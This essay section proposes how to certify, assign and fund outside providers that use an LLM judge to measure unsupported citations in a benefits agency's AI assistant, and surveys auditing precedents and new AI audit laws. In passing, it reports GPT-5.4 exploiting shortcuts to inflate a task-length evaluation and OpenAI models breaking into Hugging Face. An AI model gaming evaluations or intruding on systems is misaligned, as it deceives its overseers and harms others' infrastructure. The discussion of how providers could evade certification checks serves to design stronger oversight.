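The suspension showed that a certifier can act against the dominant firm in its market, but also that a suspension does little without a substitute. Broadcasters and advertisers kept using Nielsen's unaccredited ratings for those 19 months because no other measurement was as widely accepted. The ombudsman would likewise have to keep relying on the benefits probe if it lost its certificate and nobody had kept up the hand-labelled samples.

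The comparison with AI fails because the incentives differ. Broadcasters want high ratings and advertisers don't want to overpay, so each side has a reason to challenge errors that favour the other. A benefits agency and its vendor would both like the reported error rate to be low, and claimants aren't party to the contract. Nielsen also measures one national market, so one audit serves every buyer, whereas a probe's error rates can differ at each agency.

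### What three documents ask of outside assessors

The AI industry has begun to write down what it expects from outsiders who test its models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers the content of their reports. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, describes assessments that developers arrange. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits of whole companies. A certifier could use parts of all three, though none of them is about probes.

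| | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' competence | No requirements | Expertise that suits the risk | Tiered credentials, with endorsements for specialities |
| Method | A stated claim, and checks for anything that could distort the score | Clear documentation, including limitations and uncertainties | Enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work |
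| Security | Reports can leave out sensitive details | Assessors show that they can protect information before they get access | Strong confidentiality, with summaries for the public |
| After a change | Report changes to the test set-up | No rule for renewal | The certificate is flagged or downgraded until somebody reviews it |

OpenAI gives the most concrete advice on reports. An evaluator should state what claim the test supports, which system it tested, with what tools and budget, and how it looked for misleading results. OpenAI cites an example of a misleading result from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

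Several of OpenAI's checks have equivalents for a probe. "Broken problems", such as test questions with a wrong answer key, correspond to mislabelled cases, and refusals correspond to answers the judge couldn't score. The playbook doesn't cover who is competent to write such a report, and these evaluators test OpenAI's own models.

The Forum's report is more useful on how to check someone else's work, and describes three ways to do it: repeat the tests, examine whether the method measures what it claims to measure, and follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. A document review can show that a well-run test measured the wrong thing, but it would miss coding errors that repeating the test can expose. The Forum acknowledges that accreditation standards for assessors are at an early stage and that few organisations can do this work.

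*Frontier AI Auditing* goes furthest towards certifying assessors. Its 2026 proposal would accredit organisations based on their qualified staff and quality-management systems, with a separate body to oversee them. It also suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit, and measuring whether auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. These checks would reveal careless work, but two auditors can agree and both be wrong. None of the three documents sets a pass mark for an assessor's accuracy on cases with known answers, though the payment-card industry has had one for years.

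### Scope, staff and the method file

No certification procedure for AI probes exists to copy, so what follows is a proposal for the benefits probe, assembled mostly from these precedents.

The certifier starts with the scope, because every later test depends on it. The scope specifies the quantity measured (the monthly share of unsupported answers), the setting (English-language benefits answers that cite official guidance) and the exact version of the probe. It allows readings to be used to estimate rates, but not to decide individual cases. The provider must apply for a wider scope before selling a completeness probe or working for a hospital.

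The certifier would also test staff competence. PCI SSC's minimum of two qualified people is sensible, since a firm with only one has no cover when that person is ill. The benefits provider needs somebody who understands the statistics and somebody who can read benefit rules. The certifier could have them label 100 answers and compare their labels with those agreed by experienced caseworkers. It could also give them a month's flags that produce a corrected rate below zero, and ask for the error rate. A competent analyst would suspect a problem with the probe instead of reporting zero.

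The telephone role-play is also worth copying. A certifier who plays an agency's engineer might mention in passing that the traces contain document numbers but not the text of the paragraphs. The provider should refuse to start until it gets that text.

The provider then submits a method file with the rubric, the cut-off, the judge model, the validation results, the rule for answers it can't score and the formula for the monthly figure. The certifier repeats the calculations from the individual verdicts and must keep the file secret from the agency and the vendor.

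### The blind proficiency test

ASTM (2004) defines a proficiency test for emission testers as a way to evaluate their performance against given criteria. For the benefits probe, a body independent of the provider and the agency prepares 1,300 new cases, of which 1,000 are acceptable answers and 300 are answers with planted faults. The provider doesn't know which are which.

If the provider received these 1,300 cases as a separate batch, its staff could mark them by hand and submit their verdicts as the probe's. At two minutes each, this would take about 43 hours. The organiser should therefore hide the cases among 20,000 old answers and require the verdicts within the probe's normal time limit. Marking everything by hand would then take more than 700 hours.

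The requirement is a sensitivity above 0.85, with 95% confidence. A score of 86% isn't enough, because a slightly worse probe could get it by luck. The organiser therefore calculates a cautious lower limit for the true sensitivity, and this limit has to exceed 0.85. A common choice is the one-sided Wilson bound:

L = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted faults that the probe found, n is the number planted, and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence.

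Suppose one provider takes a short test and finds 90 of 100 faults:

L = (0.9 + 0.0135 − 0.0512) / 1.0271 = 0.84

It fails. Another provider takes the full test and finds 270 of 300:

L = (0.9 + 0.0045 − 0.0288) / 1.0090 = 0.87

It passes. Both found 90% of the faults, but the longer test gives stronger evidence.

Giving every provider the longer test would resolve the apparent unfairness to the first provider. To pass, a probe must detect at least 91 of 100 faults in the short test or 266 of 300 in the long one. A probe with a true sensitivity of 0.90 has about a 45% chance of passing the short test and about an 81% chance of passing the long one. A probe with a true sensitivity of 0.85, which should fail, has about a 5% chance of passing each test.

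A test of sensitivity alone is easy to game, because a probe that flagged every answer would find all 300 faults. The certifier also needs to set a minimum specificity, for example above 0.93 with the same confidence. A probe that passes 950 of the 1,000 acceptable answers has a lower bound on specificity of about 0.937, which is just enough. Specificity matters more than sensitivity for the monthly figure, because false alarms distort that figure most.

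The choice of faults can also make the test too easy. Suppose half of the 300 are blatant and half are subtle, and a probe finds all 150 blatant faults but 120 of the subtle ones. It passes with 270, although its lower bound for subtle faults is 0.74. The certificate should give the result for each kind of fault, and the certifier may want to set a minimum for each. The certificate should also state that the faults were planted, because the probe may catch a smaller share of real ones.

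The Wilson formula assumes that the cases are independent. They would not be if an organiser made the 300 faults by altering each of 30 answers in ten ways, because a judge that misreads one answer could then fail all ten of its cases. If results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 faults carry about as much information as 107 independent ones (300 / 2.8), and finding 90% of the faults is no longer enough to pass.

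Retakes also make it more likely that an inadequate probe will pass. A probe with a true sensitivity of 0.85 has about a 4% chance of passing the long test once, but a 12% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. PCI SSC charges for each retest and may make an applicant that has failed three times wait, or refuse it another attempt. The probe certifier should do the same, use new cases each time and publish the number of attempts.

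### The check at the agency

Passing on prepared cases shows that the probe can work. It then has to pass again where the agency will use it, just as a chimney monitor has to pass on the chimney where it is installed.

The certifier first checks that records reach the provider intact. It asks the assistant 200 questions through the public page, saves the replies and the cited paragraphs, and compares them with what the provider received. Redaction should be the only difference. If none of the 200 records is missing, shortened or otherwise altered, the certifier can be 95% confident that the true share of damaged records is below 1.5%. The test can detect software faults, but not an agency that recognises the questions and handles their records differently, so the ombudsman's own monthly questions have to continue.

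The certifier next checks the software that produces the figure, as the emission rules require for a plant's data-handling system. It feeds the software 100,000 invented verdicts, of which 6,000 are "unsupported", and expects a corrected rate of about 1.2%. It then marks 2,000 of the verdicts as timed out and confirms that they appear as "not measured" and don't count as passes or failures.

Finally, the certifier confirms that the correction uses error rates from this agency's own answers. The rates from the proficiency test may not apply to this agency, because the prepared cases came from several agencies. The provider already has a reference set from its validation work, and independent caseworkers can relabel a random sample of it to check the labels.

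The certificate should name the agency. If the provider sells the same probe to a second agency, the proficiency result still applies as long as its scope covers the new use, but the installation needs a new check.

### Security, changes and complaints

PCI SSC's security rules are mostly ordinary good practice: encryption, restricted access, confidentiality agreements for staff, and no customer data on systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. The Forum's principle that assessors should prove their security before they receive access is also appropriate for the provider, which would otherwise receive its first 100,000 conversations before showing that it could protect them.

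One payment-card rule conflicts with claimants' privacy. An ASV must keep its scan results and working papers for at least three years so that the council can examine them. The benefits provider keeps only verdicts, version numbers and hashes, not conversations. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to hold those records for three years and for the agency to keep the original conversations for as long as the law allows. The certifier can then ask the agency for a small sample of conversations and use the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them.

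The provider also has to report changes. Under the 2017 rules, an ASV must immediately notify the council of any significant change to its scanning product. The council then either confirms the approval or requires a new test within a month. A "significant" change is harder to define for an LLM judge, since adding one sentence to its rubric can alter thousands of verdicts. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AI has no agreed threshold for changes that should trigger a new certification.

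For the benefits probe, the simplest rule is to treat any change that could alter a verdict as significant. Any change that already calls for a full revalidation, such as a new judge, would also require a new proficiency test before the readings could carry the certificate. A new layout for the monthly report would only require a notice. Providers would probably complain about the cost, but the rule would encourage them to save up small improvements and test them together, which would make the monthly figures easier to compare.

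The certifier needs a route for complaints from the agency, the ombudsman, claimants and the provider's own employees. The provider must also be able to challenge its test result. The payment-card rules on appeals are too strict to copy. An ASV can appeal within 14 days if something outside its control, such as a technical failure at the laboratory, caused it to fail, but the council will not change the laboratory's technical findings.

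That may be fair for an open port, but a label on a citation can be mistaken. Suppose a provider finds 265 of the 300 planted faults, one short of the pass mark, and argues that two of the answers it missed were not faulty. People who were not involved in the original labelling agree. The organiser removes both cases, and the provider passes with 265 out of 298. If other providers took the same test, the organiser has to rescore them too.

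### Surveillance and suspension

If the test is annual, nobody outside the provider checks the probe's accuracy for the other eleven months. The provider runs its own control cases every week, but it also reports the results. The certifier could plant 25 new faults in the feed each month and tell the provider afterwards which they were, so that it can leave them out of the monthly figure.

A test this small can't measure sensitivity precisely, but it can detect a large drop. A probe with 90% sensitivity would find 18 or fewer of the 25 only about 1% of the time. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, that would happen about two-thirds of the time. After a year, the certifier would also have 300 results to use for the renewal, provided the probe hadn't changed. The certifier should add new kinds of fault as caseworkers find them, just as the ASV test adds new vulnerabilities.

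If a vendor hasn't passed PCI SSC's annual test within 30 days of the due date, its entry on the public list turns red. After 90 days, PCI SSC removes the entry. The vendor can return by passing the test before day 120, but after that it has to start a new application. Firms that lose their status for other reasons, such as misleading the council, normally have to wait six months before they reapply.

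A vendor whose entry is red can usually go on scanning. The same rule would be reasonable for the benefits probe if the provider had missed a training course or sent in its paperwork late. But if the probe had failed on accuracy, the certifier should suspend the certificate at once, because the ombudsman could otherwise receive two or three wrong monthly figures. The certifier should also publish the reason and name the earliest month that might be affected. During the suspension, the agency's hand-labelled sample would supply the figure, a fallback the television industry lacked in 2021.

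### Whether the science is ready

One objection to certifying probe providers is that it is too early. Researchers still disagree about how to evaluate AI systems, and LLM judges can be much less accurate in one subject than in another. A certificate could make weak measurements look established. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking and that standards usually take years to update, while AI can change within months.

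Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer a version of this objection about certifying AI systems by arguing that leading developers already produce much of the evidence, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that the remaining task is to standardise and verify it. Certification could start with lower tiers based on what organisations can measure now and require more at higher tiers.

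This reply works less well for probes. A monitoring log records a judge's verdicts but not how many of them are wrong, and standardising the logs wouldn't change that. Tiers could also mislead the ombudsman, who might take a bronze certificate earned for good paperwork as a sign of accuracy.

A better reply is to certify less, by limiting each certificate to a named quantity and setting. A certificate could read, "In September 2026, version 4.2 flagged 270 of 300 planted citation faults and 50 of 1,000 acceptable answers, in English-language benefits guidance." This requires agreement about 1,300 labels, which is difficult but possible, rather than a general theory of trustworthy AI. Laboratories already hold accreditation for particular tests in the same way.

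A drawback of limiting the certificate is that people will leave out the limits when they describe it. The agency's press office will want to write "certified AI", and few claimants will look up the scope. The certifier can allow its name to be used only with approved wording, such as "An outside firm checks whether this assistant's citations support its answers", and a link to the test results. It would also have to enforce this rule, since the agency benefits more from an exaggerated claim than from an accurate one.

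The science may also be too immature for any probe to pass. The eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested would probably have met the sensitivity requirement, but they wrongly rejected at least 18% of supported claims, more than the 7% allowed here. Judges that read one short paragraph may do better. If no probe passes, the certifier should issue no certificates, and the agency should rely on hand-labelled samples until one does. The certifier should also refuse to certify a score for claimants' wellbeing for now, because nobody has a set of conversations with agreed answers to test it on.

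## Who authorises and pays probe providers

A certificate can show that a provider is able to measure accurately, but the provider may still have a reason to be lenient. Suppose the benefits agency chooses its own probe provider, pays it $240,000 a year and can end the contract at a month's notice. If the provider reports that 5% of answers are faulty, give or take 1.5 points, the agency has to withdraw its assistant, because the whole interval is above the 3% limit. If it reports 3.8% with the same margin, the assistant stays in service and the provider probably keeps the contract. The provider's judgements can lean towards leniency without anyone suggesting anything dishonest, because it makes dozens of small choices, such as how to label a link to the paragraph just above the right one, and knows which result its customer wants.

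Evaluators of AI models describe similar pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Neither remark shows that an evaluator changed a result. The best evidence that payment can change results comes from pollution auditing in India.

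### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many plants to hire a private firm to audit their pollution every year. Normally the plant picks the auditor and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, got a different arrangement:

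1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever it reported.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the readings.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true share was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the system mattered more than the firms' honesty.

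Plants under the new arrangement also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The pollution limits had not changed, but a plant could no longer count on a report showing that it met them, and the regulator could impose heavy penalties on the worst offenders.

The plants in the experiment received the changes as a package, so the results don't cleanly separate how much each one contributed. A scheme that adopts only the central fund, for example, might not get the same improvement.

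### What would carry over to probes

It would be fairly simple for the ombudsman to pick a provider at random from a list of certified firms. This would also stop the agency from trying several probes and keeping the one that gives the most favourable results. But the list needs at least three or four firms, and each has to be able to connect to the assistant without months of engineering. A probe layer would help them do that.

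Central payment needs no change. A hand-labelled sample of live answers would replace the repeat readings. The agency's own caseworkers should not label it, because they work for the organisation being measured, but the ombudsman could borrow caseworkers from another agency. She should tie any bonus to accuracy on both faulty and acceptable answers, because a bonus only for finding faults would encourage false alarms.

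A pollution auditor can take its equipment to another plant the next day, but a probe provider needs a new reference set for each agency, which takes 1,300 labelled answers in the example. Drawing a new provider every year would waste much of that work, so a three-year term seems more sensible, with early removal only for failing an accuracy check.

Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's plants. If monitoring is voluntary, an agency that draws a strict provider can drop monitoring. To prevent this, the agency would have to commit to monitoring before the draw, or a law would have to require the probe.

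### Licensing the verifiers

The most prominent American proposal keeps the market in auditors but lets the government decide who may join it. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by the AI policy non-profit Fathom, describes a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses the IVOs. Each IVO works out technical criteria for those outcomes and checks the companies that volunteer. A company that passes earns a seal of approval, and the state may also give it some legal protection. The government can revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence.

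Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea in 2023. In their version, the private regulators could also impose serious penalties on a developer without losing it as a paying client.

Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that the United States has already tried this with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid a government-certified rating agency to grade the bundle. If one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to another. Scholl argues that leniency was rational for the agencies because strict ones lost business at once, while any punishment for lenient ones was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. He adds that some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product because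 they don't bear all of the risk.

Supporters of IVOs cite the same incentives as a reason for government oversight. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC (2026) that without such oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under Fathom's plan, the threat of losing their licence is meant to deter them.

The threat works only if a lenient firm is likely enough to get caught. Suppose a probe provider would lose half its clients if it reported bad readings honestly. If it gave lenient readings, it would keep them all unless the licensing body noticed, in which case it would lose its licence and every client. The provider can then expect to keep more clients by being lenient if the chance of getting caught is below 50%. For the rating agencies, that chance was presumably far lower.

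The chance of detection could be much higher for a citation probe. If an assistant's true error rate is 5%, the provider could let the judge's sensitivity slip from 90% to 70%, keep correcting for 90% and publish an error rate of 3.8%. The certifier's monthly batches of planted faults would have about a 96% chance of exposing this within three months.

A cleverer provider would leave the judge unchanged and report its specificity as 94% instead of the true 95%. This would lower the published rate to 3.9%, and planted faults would not reveal it. To catch this, the licensing body would have to obtain the judge's verdicts on acceptable cases and recalculate the specificity itself.

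Scholl's objection is therefore stronger against IVOs that judge catastrophic risk than against a provider that counts bad citations every month, because a mistake about catastrophic risk may not be visible until there is a catastrophe.

He also considers random assignment, part of the remedy discussed for rating agencies, and argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. Probe providers could still compete under random assignment if the ombudsman gave more agencies to the firms that did best in the blind proficiency test, and they would then be competing to satisfy her instead of the agencies.

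### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state framework for IVOs. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria. No company has to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law therefore allows the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor.

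Applicants must list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The state doesn't have to test these on cases with known answers, but it could add such a test when it writes the criteria. It must convene working groups on standards and criteria, which would be a good place to suggest one.

It isn't clear that a probe provider could become an IVO. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", and the law defines an AI audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. A probe that counts unsupported citations would qualify only if a state law required citations to be supported. The definition in an earlier draft, summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which would have suited probes better. On the other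 hand, the final law lets an organisation register without doing compliance audits, and its criteria refer to AI systems "in operation".

The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Auditors may not take on a client if a financial or other relationship would impair their independence. An earlier version barred them from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final version includes only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit.

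### Illinois and Washington

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to make audits compulsory, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under its enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

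The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law's requirements, mainly whether it wrote, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan could be weak even if the developer follows it fully. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise, but nobody has to test its measuring tools. The benefits agency falls outside the law because it doesn't train models. Its vendor might be covered, but an auditor looking for catastrophic risks would have no reason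 to examine advice about housing allowance.

Other American governments are still deciding. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes a federal discussion draft that would make large developers hire licensed IVOs and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, also relies on IVOs, and Fathom helped draft it.

The White House has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented technology executives with a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. CNBC reported that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open.

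### Europe and BSI's new schemes

The EU's AI Act uses "notified bodies", private organisations that national authorities designate to assess products before sale. Only some high-risk AI systems need this assessment, mainly biometric ones such as systems that identify people at a distance. For most other high-risk uses, including decisions about who is eligible for public benefits, the developer assesses its own system. The benefits assistant only answers questions, so it may not count as high-risk.

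A notified body reviews the technical documentation and the developer's quality-management system, then returns for periodic audits. The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems in use. This is closer to what a probe does, but developers can do it themselves. The deadline for the listed high-risk uses has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

BSI launched three schemes on 14 October 2026. One prepares biometric systems for this procedure, but it is a pilot because BSI has not yet been designated. Biometric Update reports that DEKRA, a German testing company, has accreditation from the Dutch national body for the same kinds of system but has not announced a designation. Neither firm can therefore issue the certificate the Act requires yet.

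BSI's second scheme, the test that the benefits agency could buy, covers finished language-model applications. The third uses NIST's risk-management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 to assess how a company manages the risks of one AI product. A company that passes gets a certificate and may display BSI's Mark of Trust. The agency could earn that mark for careful procedures even if 5% of its assistant's answers were faulty.

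### The California report of November 2026

The law closest to requiring continuous outside measurement is still a proposal. In November the Government Operations Agency published a report written with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield. It recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency.

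The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose them. This is close to the Gujarat design, though the state might not assign auditors at random. A separate recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees companies pay auditors. CalMatters reports that the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to auditing.

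None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and it could not take up new bills before 7 December. The report also covers only catastrophic risk. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make other harms easier to evaluate later. That may be true of the licensing procedure, but a test of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons has little in common with a reference set of benefit rules.

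| Law or scheme | Status | What it covers | Does it test the assessor's instruments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary; criteria due by 2028 | Assessments of AI risks; frequency not fixed | No, but applicants must describe their methods |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration from 2029 | Individual audits of controls needed to comply with state law | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory from 2028 for the largest developers | A yearly audit, mainly of risk management | No |
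| EU AI Act | Compulsory for some high-risk systems; main deadline now December 2027 | Assessment before sale and periodic audits of management systems | It sets competence rules for notified bodies, but no accuracy test for a probe |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Left to each company | No |
| BSI biometric scheme | Pilot | Documents and management systems | None announced |
| BSI language-model scheme | Available | A one-off performance test | None announced |
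| BSI risk-management scheme | Available | Management of one product's risks | None announced |
| California's November report | Proposal | Ongoing assessment by licensed IVOs | Not in the published summaries |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have promised to give outsiders access before any law requires it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period and can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a safety test that the company quietly dropped. But an evaluator's impressions don't provide comparable monthly figures, so embedding complements a probe rather than replacing it.

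Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. It will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits that plan to use their own money.

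In October, soon after the pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in a spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors, was finalising contracts with them and would announce details in the coming weeks.

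CNBC's report doesn't establish which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, and staff can have good reasons to tell an evaluator what management would rather keep quiet. Either way, an evaluator who relies on conversations with employees learns less once they become afraid. A probe relies less on these conversations because the traces arrive automatically, but an engineer who knows some are missing still needs a safe way to report it. The contract with the benefits agency should name what information staff may give the provider. California's November report would also extend the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

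METR has tried to avoid dependence by refusing payment. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That month it published its investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said it had accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work.

METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) values these credits at about $400,000 and adds that the model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. Credits are less worrying than cash, since METR couldn't spend them on salaries. But OpenAI could have withheld them, and an investigator without them would have had to pay for model use or do less. The benefits provider avoids this problem by running an open-weight judge model on its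 own computers.

Donations also have limits as a way to fund probes. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and works on a few of the world's most advanced AI systems. Donors are unlikely to pay for monthly citation checks at every benefits agency, so those checks need another source of funding.

### Four ways to pay

The benefits probe costs $240,000 a year for 1.2 million answers, or 20 cents an answer. The agency, a group of operators, the relying parties or the state could pay for it. The table compares these four arrangements. The legal position will vary between countries.

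| Who pays | Likely pressure on the readings | Who controls publication | Who can act on a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Towards a low error rate | The operator, unless the contract says otherwise | The operator, which may benefit from the mistake |
| A pooled levy on operators | Weak, if the fund chooses the provider | The fund, under one rule for everyone | The fund, by withholding fees or suing |
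| Relying parties | Towards whatever suits the payer | The payer, which may keep the figures private | The payer, for its own losses |
| The state | Depends on which part of the state pays | The body that pays, subject to public-records law | The body that pays, if it is willing to admit the mistake |

**The operating agency** can authorise and pay the provider itself, which is the easiest arrangement to set up. The contract should fix the fee, run for a long term and give the provider the right to publish. Otherwise, the agency could release only the good figures. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff.

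If ten agencies run similar assistants, each could pay a levy of 20 cents an answer into a shared fund that assigns the providers. An agency would owe the money whether its result was good or bad, so it couldn't threaten to withhold the fee. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes paying evaluators from a pool of company and government money, partly because bond sellers could shop around for favourable ratings before 2008. But if the agencies appointed the fund's managers, they could still choose lenient ones.

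**Relying parties.** An ombudsman who pays for the probe can choose it and publish what it finds. Other relying parties may have different interests. An insurer might welcome a high error rate that justifies a higher premium, and would probably keep accurate figures from its competitors. Publishing the figures also creates a free-rider problem, because everyone who uses them would prefer that somebody else paid for the probe.

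**The state.** Public funding isn't fully independent in this example, because the benefits agency is part of the state and a bad reading would embarrass the minister who oversees it. The money should come through the ombudsman's office or the national audit office, with a budget that the minister can't cut partway through the term.

All four arrangements need a separate rule on publication. Illinois lets the developer redact an auditor's report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Regulators might also get only the redacted version, a gap that California's report proposes to close. The benefits probe's monthly figure, interval and count of unmeasured answers contain no trade secrets, so the agency shouldn't be able to redact them.

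### Who is liable for a bad reading

Suppose the provider reports an error rate of 3.8% when the true rate is 5%, and the assistant stays in service. About 5,000 faulty answers a month continue to reach claimants, and some claimants lose money. If the agency is the provider's only customer, it may also be the only party that can sue for breach of contract, even though it benefited from the low figure. A claimant would usually have to show that the provider owed them a legal duty, which is difficult for someone who has never dealt with the provider. The ombudsman could enforce the contract if she were named as a party to it.

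The contract should make the provider liable for failures it controls, such as using an unapproved judge, hiding unmeasured answers or reporting a false specificity. The provider should carry insurance for these failures, because a small firm could not pay thousands of claimants. It shouldn't be liable for every wrong figure, because even a perfectly run probe with a 95% interval will sometimes miss the true rate by chance. But a very low cap on damages would leave it with too little liability. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000.

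A good reading could also protect the agency in court, which would make a lenient probe more valuable to it. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. The final law dropped this presumption, and an audit that follows one of the law's standards is now relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The same rule would be sensible for probes, because a low average error rate is weak evidence that the agency took care with a particular claimant.

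### An arrangement for the benefits assistant

The ombudsman should choose the provider at random from certified firms for a three-year term. The provider should receive a fixed fee, funded by a levy on every agency with a similar assistant. The ombudsman should manage the fund, since the agencies would otherwise be appointing their own monitor. Caseworkers from another agency should relabel a sample of answers every three months, and the provider should publish its figure without asking anyone's permission.

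This needs several certified providers, and there don't appear to be any yet. Until there are, the ombudsman could pick one firm herself, pay it from the levy and give more weight to the hand-labelled samples than to whether the firm is certified. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. The ombudsman should therefore start with agencies that want to know their error rate, and ask for a legal duty once at least one probe has worked for a year.
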